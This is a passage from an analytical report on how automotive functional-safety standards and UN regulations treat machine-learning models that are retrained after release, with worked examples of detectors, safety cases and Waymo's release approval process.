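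None of the 12 requires a comparison between a retrained model and the version it replaces. The safety envelope, an architectural idea, is probably the most useful one for frequent retraining. An ordinary program performs the safety-critical function, such as stopping for any obstacle, and the learned component only improves the driving within the limits the program sets. The maker could then retrain the learned component often without changing the program or most of the evidence for it. This works only if the maker can state the safety requirement completely and accept the more cautious behaviour that results.

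ISO 26262 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, which is a bigger obstacle for learned components than it looks. Salay and Czarnecki take the requirement to mean that every failure on a known test case is serious, whatever the ASIL. The standard tolerates a low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them, but programmers can fix every software error they know about. A learned component typically still makes some errors on its test set, and retraining to remove one may introduce others.

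The counts also don't measure how well the surviving methods work, a criticism that Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) make of the Waterloo analyses in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. A method can apply to a neural network and still miss the failures that matter. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and wrote that no certification method for learned software yet existed.

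### Is a retrained model still the same component?

ISO 26262 treats software as a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function, which lets an assessor understand a complex system piece by piece. Salay and colleagues objected that retraining can undermine this stability. Retraining may give a different result even on the same data, and two versions that behave alike can have very different internal structures. That makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

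The objection is strongest for end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Even if researchers could identify the parts of such a network that find lanes or plan a path, training on slightly different data could rearrange those parts arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components, with ordinary software connecting them. A lane detector, for example, would then keep its place and interface in the design however much retraining changed its weights.

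A common reply is that a released model is just a file. Radlak and colleagues want software development to produce "frozen models", including the weights, that nobody modifies again. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) treats the weights as at least as essential as the code that runs the network. If the computation is deterministic, the same file gives the same output for the same input. A maker can put the file under version control with the training data and code, as it would any other software.

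This is a good answer to the worry that nobody knows which model is in the car. It also means that the standard's idea of a fixed design does not rule out a neural network, as long as the car does not learn on the road. But it doesn't answer the objection about reusing evidence, because version control shows that the weights have changed but not which tests the changes invalidate. Each version can therefore be a fixed design and still need most of its test evidence to be produced again.

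Radlak and colleagues accept that new versions will keep coming and try to build them into the process. They start the machine learning work in the concept phase, whereas Salay and colleagues had kept it inside software components. In their lane-keeping example, the safety requirements include retraining. The vehicle must detect unfamiliar road scenes and send them to a server, and the maker must use them to update the model and then send the new version to the car. The change management plan covers continuous delivery and lists foreseeable reasons for an update, such as anomalies in the field or new legal requirements.

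The proposal is attractive mainly because all of this fits into the existing standard. But planning for a change does not make the changed model safe, and Radlak and colleagues call their work preliminary. Fully validating it would require collecting a dataset based on written requirements, using it to develop a system and testing that system on the road.

### The third edition

The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) was published in November 2011 and covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second followed in December 2018 and added trucks, buses, motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors. When an older system was altered, the first edition applied only to the modifications, a rule that is hard to apply to a neural network whose weights have nearly all changed. Under the second edition, the maker adapts the whole safety lifecycle to the alteration.

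The timetable for the third edition has moved more than once. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) gave a publication date of sometime in 2027. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, thought the last quarter of 2027 likely. The German standards body DIN's entry for the management part, *ISO/DIS 26262-2*, lists October 21, 2024 as the start of the project. By July 2026, *Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, gave a later publication date, the second quarter of 2028, with the 12-week vote by national bodies in the last quarter of 2027.

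That forecast now looks too late. According to the Serbian national standards body, ISO opened the vote on Part 8 on October 14, 2026, about a year ahead of the Omnex timetable. A twelve-week vote would end on January 6, 2027. Norway's standards shop also lists an ISO draft of the third edition of the software part. Omnex had allowed roughly half a year between the vote and publication, and a similar gap would put the new edition in 2027 after all. It could still slip if the vote brings many technical comments, and the software part had already received the most comments on the first draft, about 300. Even with publication in mid-2027, a model updated every six weeks would have gone through about 74 versions since the second edition.

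The plans for machine learning are modest. In 2024 UL expected the new edition to adapt the software part to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration, give guidelines for handling training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. In July 2026 Omnex still listed machine learning validation, including training data and neural network drift, among the gaps for the committee to address.

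ISO 26262 may be hard to keep aligned with ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO is already due to revise the latter. Ward raised this difficulty in 2024, noting how fast AI standards were developing. Alignment could depend largely on how the new edition of ISO 26262 cites ISO/PAS 8800. Under ISO's rules, a dated reference applies only to the edition cited, while an undated one applies to the latest edition. An undated reference would bring new AI requirements into ISO 26262 before its own next revision, but carmakers would then have to follow a text that could change while they were developing a vehicle.

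The draft of Part 8 also keeps the standard's exclusion of nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. If a lane detector runs as designed but misreads unfamiliar road markings, that error would still fall outside ISO 26262.

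## SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

Errors of this kind come under a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO first published it in 2019 as a 54-page Publicly Available Specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. In June 2022 ISO replaced this with a 181-page International Standard, ISO 21448, which is already due for revision. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover learned components and the period after a car goes on sale, so they apply to retraining more directly than ISO 26262 does.

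### How a system without faults can be unsafe

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO (2022) gives three reasons why this may be false for a car that relies on sensors. The function may misperceive its surroundings, it may perform poorly when conditions such as the weather change, or its decisions may differ from what people expect. These problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

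The underlying weakness is either a gap in the specification or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit that makes a system unsafe in some situation even when it works as designed. If a car mishandles an uncommon road sign because the designers never listed it, the specification has a gap, whereas a camera that cannot see far enough has a performance insufficiency. The distinction is less clear for a learned detector, since a sign missing from its training data could count as either.

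A weakness does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, not a broken part. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on other conditions, such as how closely another car is following.

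SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as excessive trust in driver assistance, which ISO 26262's definition of a hazard leaves out. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, mentions a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco in which investigators found no hardware or software failure.

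### The four areas

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether they make the system behave hazardously. Most of the work is shrinking the two hazardous areas.

Suppose an emergency brake mistakes a large overhead sign for a lorry when the car comes over the top of a hill. Until somebody notices, this scenario is unknown and hazardous. Once a test car brakes for no apparent reason and the engineers reproduce the event, the scenario is known and hazardous. They can retrain the detector with pictures of such signs, make the brake wait for confirmation from the radar, or restrict the function. If tests show that the car no longer brakes for these signs, the scenario is known and not hazardous. The remaining area, unknown and not hazardous, contains scenarios that nobody thought of but that the car handles anyway.

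Engineers can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The maker sets an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk it considers reasonable, and a validation target, which is the test result that would show the criterion is met. ISO's examples are one accident per X km for the criterion and no hazardous behaviour in a Y-hour endurance run for the target, but the maker has to supply X and Y. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard has no method for measuring how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

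Koopman and Wagner doubt that finding and fixing triggering conditions will always be enough. If there are very many conditions and each is very rare, a maker may not have the money to find enough of them. For example, if 10,000 different conditions each cause dangerous braking once in a billion miles, the fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average, but fixing one will remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk.

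Retraining adds a further difficulty, because whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the version of the system. The engineers still know about the overhead sign after they retrain the detector, but the new version may brake for a bridge that the old one handled correctly. If the bridge is in their catalogue of known scenarios, they can catch the error by rerunning the whole catalogue. If it isn't, they depend on statistical evidence gathered with the old version.

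### What happens after release

The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase. It requires the maker to define a field monitoring process to keep the function safe in use, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The clause covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems.

A field finding that leads to retraining restarts part of the SOTIF process. It turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and the maker has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the engineers return to the development loop, which *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes for a pedestrian emergency brake. They modify the function, update its requirements, verify that it handles the known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones. They keep their hazard analysis and scenario catalogue.

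The standard defines a functional modification as a change to the functional specification, and retraining often leaves the specification unchanged. A maker could therefore argue that retraining a detector is not a functional modification. That argument would be weak after a field failure, because the clause on functional modifications also covers modifying the system. It is harder to dismiss when a maker retrains every month and no incident has prompted the change. In that case, the maker would have to rely on ISO 26262's change management to decide which SOTIF work to repeat.

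### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly covers retraining. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, with a focus on machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this controller, but SOTIF does not, because the controller does not need to interpret the car's surroundings. AI developed for use outside the vehicle is beyond the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, though makers can use it as a reference. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 binding requirements in ISO/PAS 8800.

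The AI safety lifecycle starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers assign to the AI system. The AI team refines these requirements, chooses a type of model and an architecture, prepares the data, trains the model, tests it and analyses its remaining errors. If the model falls short, the team repeats some of these steps or asks the vehicle's engineers to add protection elsewhere in the car. Meanwhile, the team builds an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI. Someone evaluates this argument before the vehicle's engineers integrate the AI system and validate the result.

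Clause 14 extends the lifecycle into operation. ISO lists field data collection, evaluation of field risk, countermeasures, and "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment" among the clause's topics. In All About Industries, Ricardo Camacho of Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, says the clause mandates continuous monitoring, with controlled over-the-air updates.

Clause 14 also covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, whether or not the model has changed, which is an important departure from certifying a fixed design. New kinds of signs and vehicles appear on the roads, so an argument that was sound at release can become unsound even if the model stays the same. Old test results remain valid for a frozen model under the conditions tested, but those conditions may no longer match the ones it encounters.

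Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, restates many of the requirements. Together with the topics in Clause 14, they imply roughly this sequence when a field failure leads to retraining:

1. The maker evaluates the risk and decides whether to retrain the model, restrict the function or do both.
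2. The AI team checks whether its safety requirements still hold and whether its definition of the input space, the range of inputs the AI must handle, is still adequate.
3. The team analyses what the dataset lacked and writes new data requirements, each of which it must be able to trace to a safety requirement. It then gathers, labels and checks the data.
4. It trains a new model and evaluates it on the validation data.
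5. It tests the new model alone and as part of the whole AI system, with a pass/fail criterion for every test of a component. The vehicle's engineers then confirm that the AI system still meets its safety requirements in the car.
6. The team tells those engineers about any requirement that the model meets only for some inputs.
7. It updates the assurance argument, which needs a new evaluation before the maker approves and releases the new version.

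### A stop-sign detector, trained twice

Hawkins's example is a detector that finds stop signs in camera images. The vehicle-level analysis derives three requirements from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins does not specify, and from the car's speed, its brakes and how many frames the decision software needs. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where there is one within 80 metres on the car's path. Where there is no sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per frame. It must also locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

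Hawkins combines these into a single score, the mean average precision, which depends on how many signs the detector finds, how often its detections are correct and how well it locates the signs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the detector must reach 0.90 across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. A car at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds. If the detector misses one frame in 20, scattered over that time, the car will still stop. But a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame and always finds the rest would also average 95%, and the car might drive past the signs it misses. The developer has to notice this and choose a measure that rules it out. Hawkins does require a justification that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three requirements.

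The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs not found on British roads and adds synthetic fog, rain and glare. One data requirement is to have samples of every viable combination of the six conditions. The levels Hawkins lists allow up to 1,728 combinations, but the dataset has only about 1,200 original images per class, so real photographs alone could not cover them all.

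The team starts from a network that an autonomous truck had used, trains many candidate models from it, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. People who did not develop the model prepare the verification data. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 until the simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

Hawkins goes through the lifecycle only once, but the example is detailed enough to work out a second pass. Suppose cars in the field miss stop signs lit by emergency vehicles' flashing lights, a condition not among the original six.

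| Part of the example | First version | After the flashing-light failures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements from the vehicle | 95% of frames within 80 metres, and the other two | Unchanged |
| Conditions the detector must cope with | Six, with up to 1,728 combinations | Seven, with up to 3,456 if lights are either flashing or not |
| Data | German road images plus synthetic weather and glare | New images with flashing lights, labelled and checked |
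| Model | Best trade-off among many candidates | New candidates and a new choice |
| Verification | Independent dataset, including the haze test | Extended dataset, with every test run again |
| Assurance argument | Five linked parts | The parts on conditions, data, model and verification revised |

The requirements from the vehicle still apply, as they did for the retrained lane detector. If the failures had involved fog, which is already on the list, the changes would have started with the data. In either case, the haze result applies only to the old model, so the team has to produce a new one even though nobody meant to change how the detector handles haze.

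The threshold is a minimum and does not require comparison with the previous version. If the old detector scored 0.94, a new one that scored 0.91 would pass. A new one that scored 0.95 might still miss signs that the old one found (negative flips). ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification to provide confidence that the AI system has no unintended functionality or properties. An assessor could take this to include newly introduced errors, but a direct requirement to compare versions would be clearer.

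### Applying it to continuous delivery

Repeating these steps every few weeks is hard to reconcile with continuous integration and delivery, which many software teams use. In this approach, developers merge small changes often, automated tests check each change, and the software stays ready for release. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied how ISO/PAS 8800 might fit into this way of working. They interviewed 12 people about current practice and the obstacles, used the answers to develop two planning aids, and asked six other people to evaluate them.

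Half of the 18 interviewees worked in functional or system safety. The others included AI and industry researchers, business developers, an IT architect and a standards conformance specialist. Eleven worked in Sweden and four in Germany. They averaged 21 years in industry in the first round and 14 in the second, but most were only generally familiar with ISO/PAS 8800. Their companies largely had no formal way of applying it.

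The main obstacle was that the standards expect evidence for each release, while the software changes continuously. "You can't really comply safety case for these thousands of updates," said one industry researcher, who added that auditors usually understand this and accept evidence that the company is doing some of the work. The same person alleged that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 when they do not. The bluntest remarks on the subject come from this one interviewee, and no compliance documents were inspected for the thesis.

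Other interviewees described more ordinary problems. Teams write the software first and the requirements and hazard analysis later, when changing the design costs more. Cars also come in many hardware variants. If a maker combines three cameras with four computers, each new version of a model may need testing in 12 configurations. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also cite earlier research in which updating the safety case for one bug fix took two weeks or more. With a release every six weeks, that would take at least a third of the time between releases.

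They recommend that makers sell fewer variants and check compliance with the standard in each short development cycle, and that ISO add guidance on continuous delivery. Several interviewees said managers also have to give safety work enough priority. The two planning aids show where five of the document's clauses matter most during development, and where AI tools could help. The interviewees thought preparing data had the most potential for automation and writing safety requirements the least. They rated verification, which checks a system against defined requirements, as easier to automate than validation, which involves judging whether it is safe in the real world. None of them accepted development without human involvement, mainly because AI cannot take legal responsibility.

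One functional safety specialist wanted AI to gather evidence that people now collect by hand from many places. A system safety specialist warned that an AI-written hazard analysis can read well and still be wrong. Together, these points suggest that AI could speed up the paperwork for a retrained model more easily than the judgment about whether the model is safe.

The study is better evidence of the obstacles than of the remedies, since nobody has tried the planning aids in a real development pipeline. Many of the answers concern ISO 26262 because few people had used ISO/PAS 8800. The five clauses do not include Clause 14, which covers retraining after release.

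### Who decides what is safe enough

Under both SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800, a learned system can be unsafe without a fault, and safety work has to continue after release. But they largely leave the developer to decide what level of performance is acceptable and how much a model may change before it needs complete revalidation. In its introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO calls detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk "not possible" because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document relies on an assurance argument for each project instead.

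There are good reasons not to write a fixed performance threshold into a standard. A threshold of 0.90 may suit a car that depends on its camera to find stop signs, but a car with a reliable map of them could tolerate a weaker detector. The same number would mean nothing for an engine controller. A threshold could also remain in the standard for years after engineers had found a better measure.

A general limit on the size of a change would be even harder to set. Yan and colleagues' experiment showed that retraining a model on the same data can change many of its answers. A rule that allowed a maker to add, say, 5% more training data without revalidation would therefore be a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour could shift, and so would a count of changed weights.

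An assessor has little to measure the developer's choices against. Two makers could set different thresholds for the same detector in similar cars, and both could claim to follow the document. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld review two earlier works, a 2018 study by Gauerhof and colleagues and a 2024 framework by Zafar and colleagues. Gauerhof and colleagues found no industry consensus on how much evidence is enough, and Zafar and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 offers only high-level guidance. A developer with a release due in a few days also has an incentive to judge the evidence sufficient.

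Letting the maker choose the numbers is easier to defend if it has to commit to them before it sees the new model's results. It could record the minimum score, the number of newly introduced errors it will tolerate, and the kinds of change that require full revalidation. An assessor could then check whether the maker kept to its own limits, even without a universal threshold. ISO could write such a rule before ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit in December 2030.

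## UL 4600 and the safety case that is kept up to date

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, also leaves the numbers to the developer, but it requires the developer to set out its full reasoning in a safety case and keep that case up to date after release. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UN rules on automated driving and some developers of AI models have since adopted safety cases.

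This arrangement suits retraining because a developer can revise its safety case for every release without waiting for the standards committee, which only has to revise the rules for writing safety cases.

### What the developer has to argue

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which are things the developer should consider when arguing that the requirement is met. According to Mobility Engineering, these elements range from mandatory to recommended, and include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt. Developers can skip whatever does not apply to their vehicle, but they also have to add hazards that the lists leave out.

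The safety case must still cover hazards that the developer has excluded from the operational design domain. The standard's scope, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), gives snow as an example. A developer whose cars do not operate in snow must still deal with snow that nobody forecast. The developer might argue that the cars can stop safely in their lanes, and present evidence that snow is so rare in the city where they operate that the occasional stop adds little risk.

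UL 4600 does not set a pass mark. How much risk society should accept is outside its scope and is left to law, policy and ethics. The standard also does not prescribe a design, so a developer can choose whether to use lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

UL 4600 spreads the provisions relevant to retraining over several sections. Section 8, on autonomy functions, includes machine learning. Section 14 covers lifecycle concerns, Section 15 maintenance and Section 16 metrics. The standard's scope includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, as well as updates, field data and changes in the surroundings, such as new types of object on the road.

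The development team first assesses its own safety case, and then an independent assessor examines it. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked whether the case was complete and traceable. Under the second edition, the assessor also checks the technical substance of the case, as Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* explains. The assessor can work for the same company, at arm's length from the developers, which ISO 26262 also allows.

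### A pedestrian detector, retrained

UL 4600 does not prescribe a format for safety cases, so the following fragment is invented. It concerns a robotaxi that drives at up to 30 mph in one city, and supports a broader claim that the car poses an acceptably low risk to pedestrians. A "miss" here means the detector has not reported a pedestrian near the car's path by the time the car is 30 metres away.

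| Claim | Argument | Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can stop for anyone it detects at 30 metres | It needs about 22 metres from 30 mph, including half a second to react | Brake and timing tests | Still supported, if the new model runs as fast |
| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | A worse detector would probably have failed the test | 3,000 test encounters without a miss | Unsupported until the team repeats the test |
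| The test encounters are typical of the city | The team sampled them at random from the fleet's driving | Sampling records | Needs a check that none of them entered the new training data |
| A separate lidar check catches 99% of the detector's misses | The two use different sensors, so they rarely fail on the same person | Tests on pedestrians the old detector missed | Unsupported, although nobody changed the lidar check |

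The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the old and new detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The old one mostly missed people in dark clothes, whom lidar detects well, while the new one mostly misses people half hidden behind parked cars, where lidar also works poorly. With the old detector, the lidar check reduced the car's overall miss rate to one in 100,000. If the lidar check catches only half of the new detector's misses, the car overlooks one pedestrian in 2,000, which is fifty times worse even though the detector's own miss rate has not changed.

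Change impact analysis must therefore find every claim that depends on which mistakes the old model made, as well as the test results that the old weights produced. It must also find every component that engineers tuned to the old model's output, such as planning software that brakes when the detector's confidence passes a certain level. The team has to explain why the new model could not have affected each claim they want to keep. Automated tools that tag the parts of a safety case can help with the search, but they cannot find a dependence that nobody recorded.

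### Testing the claims on the road

Safety performance indicators check this analysis. Each one measures a quantity while the system is in use and compares it with a threshold, to show whether a particular claim still holds. For the second claim in the table, the indicator could be the share of pedestrians whom the detector reports too late, with a threshold of one in 1,000. The developer can measure this without waiting for a crash, because the car's sensors usually have a clear view of a pedestrian by the time the car is close, and software can then search the log for when the detector first reported them.

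Suppose the developer first releases the new version to 5% of its fleet, and those cars cover 100,000 miles in a week. If they meet a pedestrian near their path every ten miles, they have 10,000 encounters, and a detector exactly at the threshold would be late in about ten of them. The number varies by chance, so the developer might stop the release at 20 late detections, which such a detector would reach in only about 0.3% of weeks. A detector that is late three times as often would reach 20 in 98% of weeks, but one that is late 50% more often would do so in only about one week in eight. Once the whole fleet has the update, that second detector would be late about 300 times a week instead of 200, and the developer would easily notice the difference.

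When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to find out which part of the safety case was wrong. The test encounters may not have been typical, or the city may have changed. The developer can then retrain the detector, keep the cars out of the places where it fails, or add protection elsewhere. It could also raise the threshold, which might be reasonable if the car had gained better brakes, but an assessor should ask what justifies the change.

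An indicator tests only the claim the developer has tied it to. The one above would not reveal the problem with the lidar check, because the detector's miss rate has not changed. The developer would need another indicator for pedestrians missed by both systems. In the trial week, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to five, which is enough to notice if someone is checking for them. But the car's software would have no record of these pedestrians at that distance, so the developer would have to find them another way, such as by having people review a sample of the video.

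Indicators of this kind test the smaller claims in a safety case. Developers must still argue that those claims together show the car is safe, because deaths are too rare to settle the question between updates.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides whether to release a new version of its driving system. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that any decision to use a new version, including a software upgrade, requires a fresh determination that it is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes this requirement more narrowly, as covering "safety-relevant software updates". That leaves Waymo to judge which updates are safety-relevant, though it would be hard to argue that a retrained driving model is not.

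*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for the decision. Some concern the engineering process, such as whether the team has finished its hazard analyses and verified its requirements. Others concern predicted performance. Waymo estimates how often the new version would crash at each level of severity and compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers. It also compares the new version with earlier releases, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not directly require. Further criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that block traffic.

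The decision passes through three levels of the company. Each evaluation method has an owner, who reports on the candidate version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The Board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation. The overall judgment of the twelve results is qualitative because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks into a single number. A single event can still block a release, and this has happened.

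The Safety Board decides whether and how to release a version. It can limit the driving conditions, cap the fleet's mileage, allot more of it to some cities than others, and roll the update out in phases. During the rollout, staff check whether the cars perform as predicted, and Waymo can suspend all or part of the service if they do not.

Waymo also reuses old evidence, combining tests of the new version with data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant". The balance between the two can depend on how much has changed. This is a sensible compromise between counting every old mile and counting none. But the paper gives no rule for deciding when an old result is still relevant, and the statistical methods also rely on the assumption that old results are.

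Waymo's safety case for this process is broader than the pedestrian fragment. In it, Waymo argues that if it applies its methods consistently, the driving system will be acceptably safe when it is introduced and after each later software release. In effect, Waymo is trying to show that its procedure for approving updates is safe, and then relying on that procedure for each new version. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

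If the claim is about a procedure, the evidence should include the results of its past decisions. Waymo's record since 2025 gives some grounds for doubting its procedure. The cars that drove past stopped school buses were presumably running software that had passed this review, and obeying traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria. Some errors are expected under any process that allows a small remaining risk, so a few incidents do not refute it. But Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered construction zones after corrective action, which is harder to explain this way because Waymo knew by then what to test for.

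Favarò and colleagues cite UL 4600 among the standards that have shaped the field, but they do not claim that Waymo conforms to it.

### How often the standard changes

UL maintains the standard continuously, which means that anyone can propose a change to any part of it at any time. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), the non-profit that now publishes UL's standards, sets out the steps in its *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025). (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.) The committee's chair may first send a proposal out for comment, generally for at least two weeks. The committee then votes over at least 14 days, usually while the public reviews the text. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of members must return a ballot.

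An uncontroversial change could therefore pass much faster than at ISO, where the minimum periods for a revision add up to 26 weeks. But ULSE promises its best efforts to revise or reaffirm each standard within five years, the same interval that ISO allows before its first review, and ANSI withdraws its approval only after ten years. ULSE has also stopped issuing formal interpretations, so a developer who finds a requirement unclear has to propose an amendment.

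When the first edition appeared on April 1, 2020, UL expected to update it about once a year. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) put the interval at "every year or two". UL kept to that at first. The second edition, published on March 15, 2022, had clearer rules on safety cases and the larger role for independent assessors. The third, published on March 17, 2023, extended the standard to driverless trucks, largely by adding trucking examples, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes.

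Revisions then slowed. In June 2026, 39 months after the third edition, ANSI's online store still listed that edition as the most recent in its entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Work on changes was under way by then. In a meeting notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that the UL 4600 committee would meet on April 23 to discuss proposals and the comments from a preliminary review. A model updated every six weeks would have gone through about 28 versions between the third edition and June 2026.

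The delay probably harms UL 4600 less than it would harm ISO 26262, because UL 4600 does not prescribe techniques that can become obsolete. Its prompt lists do become outdated, however. If engineers have discovered a new way for driving models to fail since 2023, it will not be on the lists, and each developer has to think of it independently.

Some developers might have had the opposite worry, that each new edition can mean reworking a finished safety case. Koopman acknowledges this risk and replies that the committee chooses its changes with older safety cases in mind. The standard also lets a developer keep using an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance. The revision history supports him, since most changes in the second edition were clarifications and little has needed rework since. Retraining is likely to cause far more rework than new editions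 do.

### Who checks the developer

A more serious objection is that a developer who chooses its own targets can choose easy ones. The prompt lists limit this freedom somewhat, because an assessor can see whether the developer has skipped a hazard, but the developer can still set a target that allows too many missed pedestrians. The usual defence is that nobody knows the right numbers, and Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. That was a good reason to publish a standard without numbers in 2020, but not to leave them out forever. Favarò and colleagues expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks once they have settled what to measure.

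Until then, Waymo at least commits to targets before each evaluation. But the paper omits them, so readers cannot judge how strict they are or whether a given release met them.

UL 4600 does not require a developer to show its safety case to the public or any outside party. The assessment report covers how far the developer conforms to the standard but leaves out the contents of the case. A company that conforms receives no certificate and might not even announce that it conforms. Koopman said that when the independent assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

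Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and the assessor does see the full safety case. That access is less reassuring when the assessor works for the developer, and Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Developers could also publish their claims, indicators and thresholds while keeping the evidence private. Some have taken steps toward this. Uber's self-driving unit released the framework of its safety case in July 2019, before UL 4600 existed, and Waymo has published its twelve criteria. A published threshold would be more useful than either, because outsiders could ask whether a new version had crossed it.

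Finally, UL 4600 is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it. California's permit rules require a safety case but do not name UL 4600. They list seven kinds of change after which the developer must update the case, and retraining the model is not in itself one of them.

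## UN regulations on software updates and automated driving

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), which took effect in January 2021, requires carmakers to check how every software update, including a retrained model, affects a vehicle's type approval. It applies in Europe and other markets that use UN vehicle regulations, and the European Union has since required it for EU type approval. On June 24, 2026, governments adopted further rules for self-driving vehicles. Like UL 4600, these rules rely on a safety case. The drafters are still discussing how much an update may change before an authority has to reassess the vehicle.

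### How R156 handles an update

Under R156, a carmaker must have a software update management system, a documented set of processes for preparing, checking and sending out updates. An approval authority audits these processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original text, the authority may check the company again at any time and withdraw the certificate. A carmaker that released a retrained model every six weeks would release 26 versions during a three-year certificate, and the authority would assess only those that the carmaker's own process identified as affecting an approval.

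For each update, the maker has to work out which vehicles will receive it and which other systems depend on the updated one. It then has to assess whether the update changes a parameter that the authority used to approve a system, or adds a function that was absent at the time. It also has to assess whether the documents behind the approval need changing and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Finally, the maker must check whether the update affects any other system needed for safe operation, even if no approval depends on that system.

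If the update has no effect on an approval, the maker records its reasoning and releases the update. Otherwise it applies for an extension, which adds the altered version to the existing approval, or for a new approval if the vehicle no longer counts as the same type. The authority can accept that the altered vehicle still complies or ask for another test report. Regulations on particular systems have their own clauses on modifications, as does UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations.)

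An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so the identifier for emergency braking under UN R152 is the R152SWIN. Inspectors can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The maker must change it when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new one, and must keep a register of all the software versions it covers, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration.

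Glama's copy also requires that a vehicle be able to return to the previous software version or reach a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This rule does not protect against a model that installs correctly but drives worse than the previous version.

### A retrained pedestrian detector

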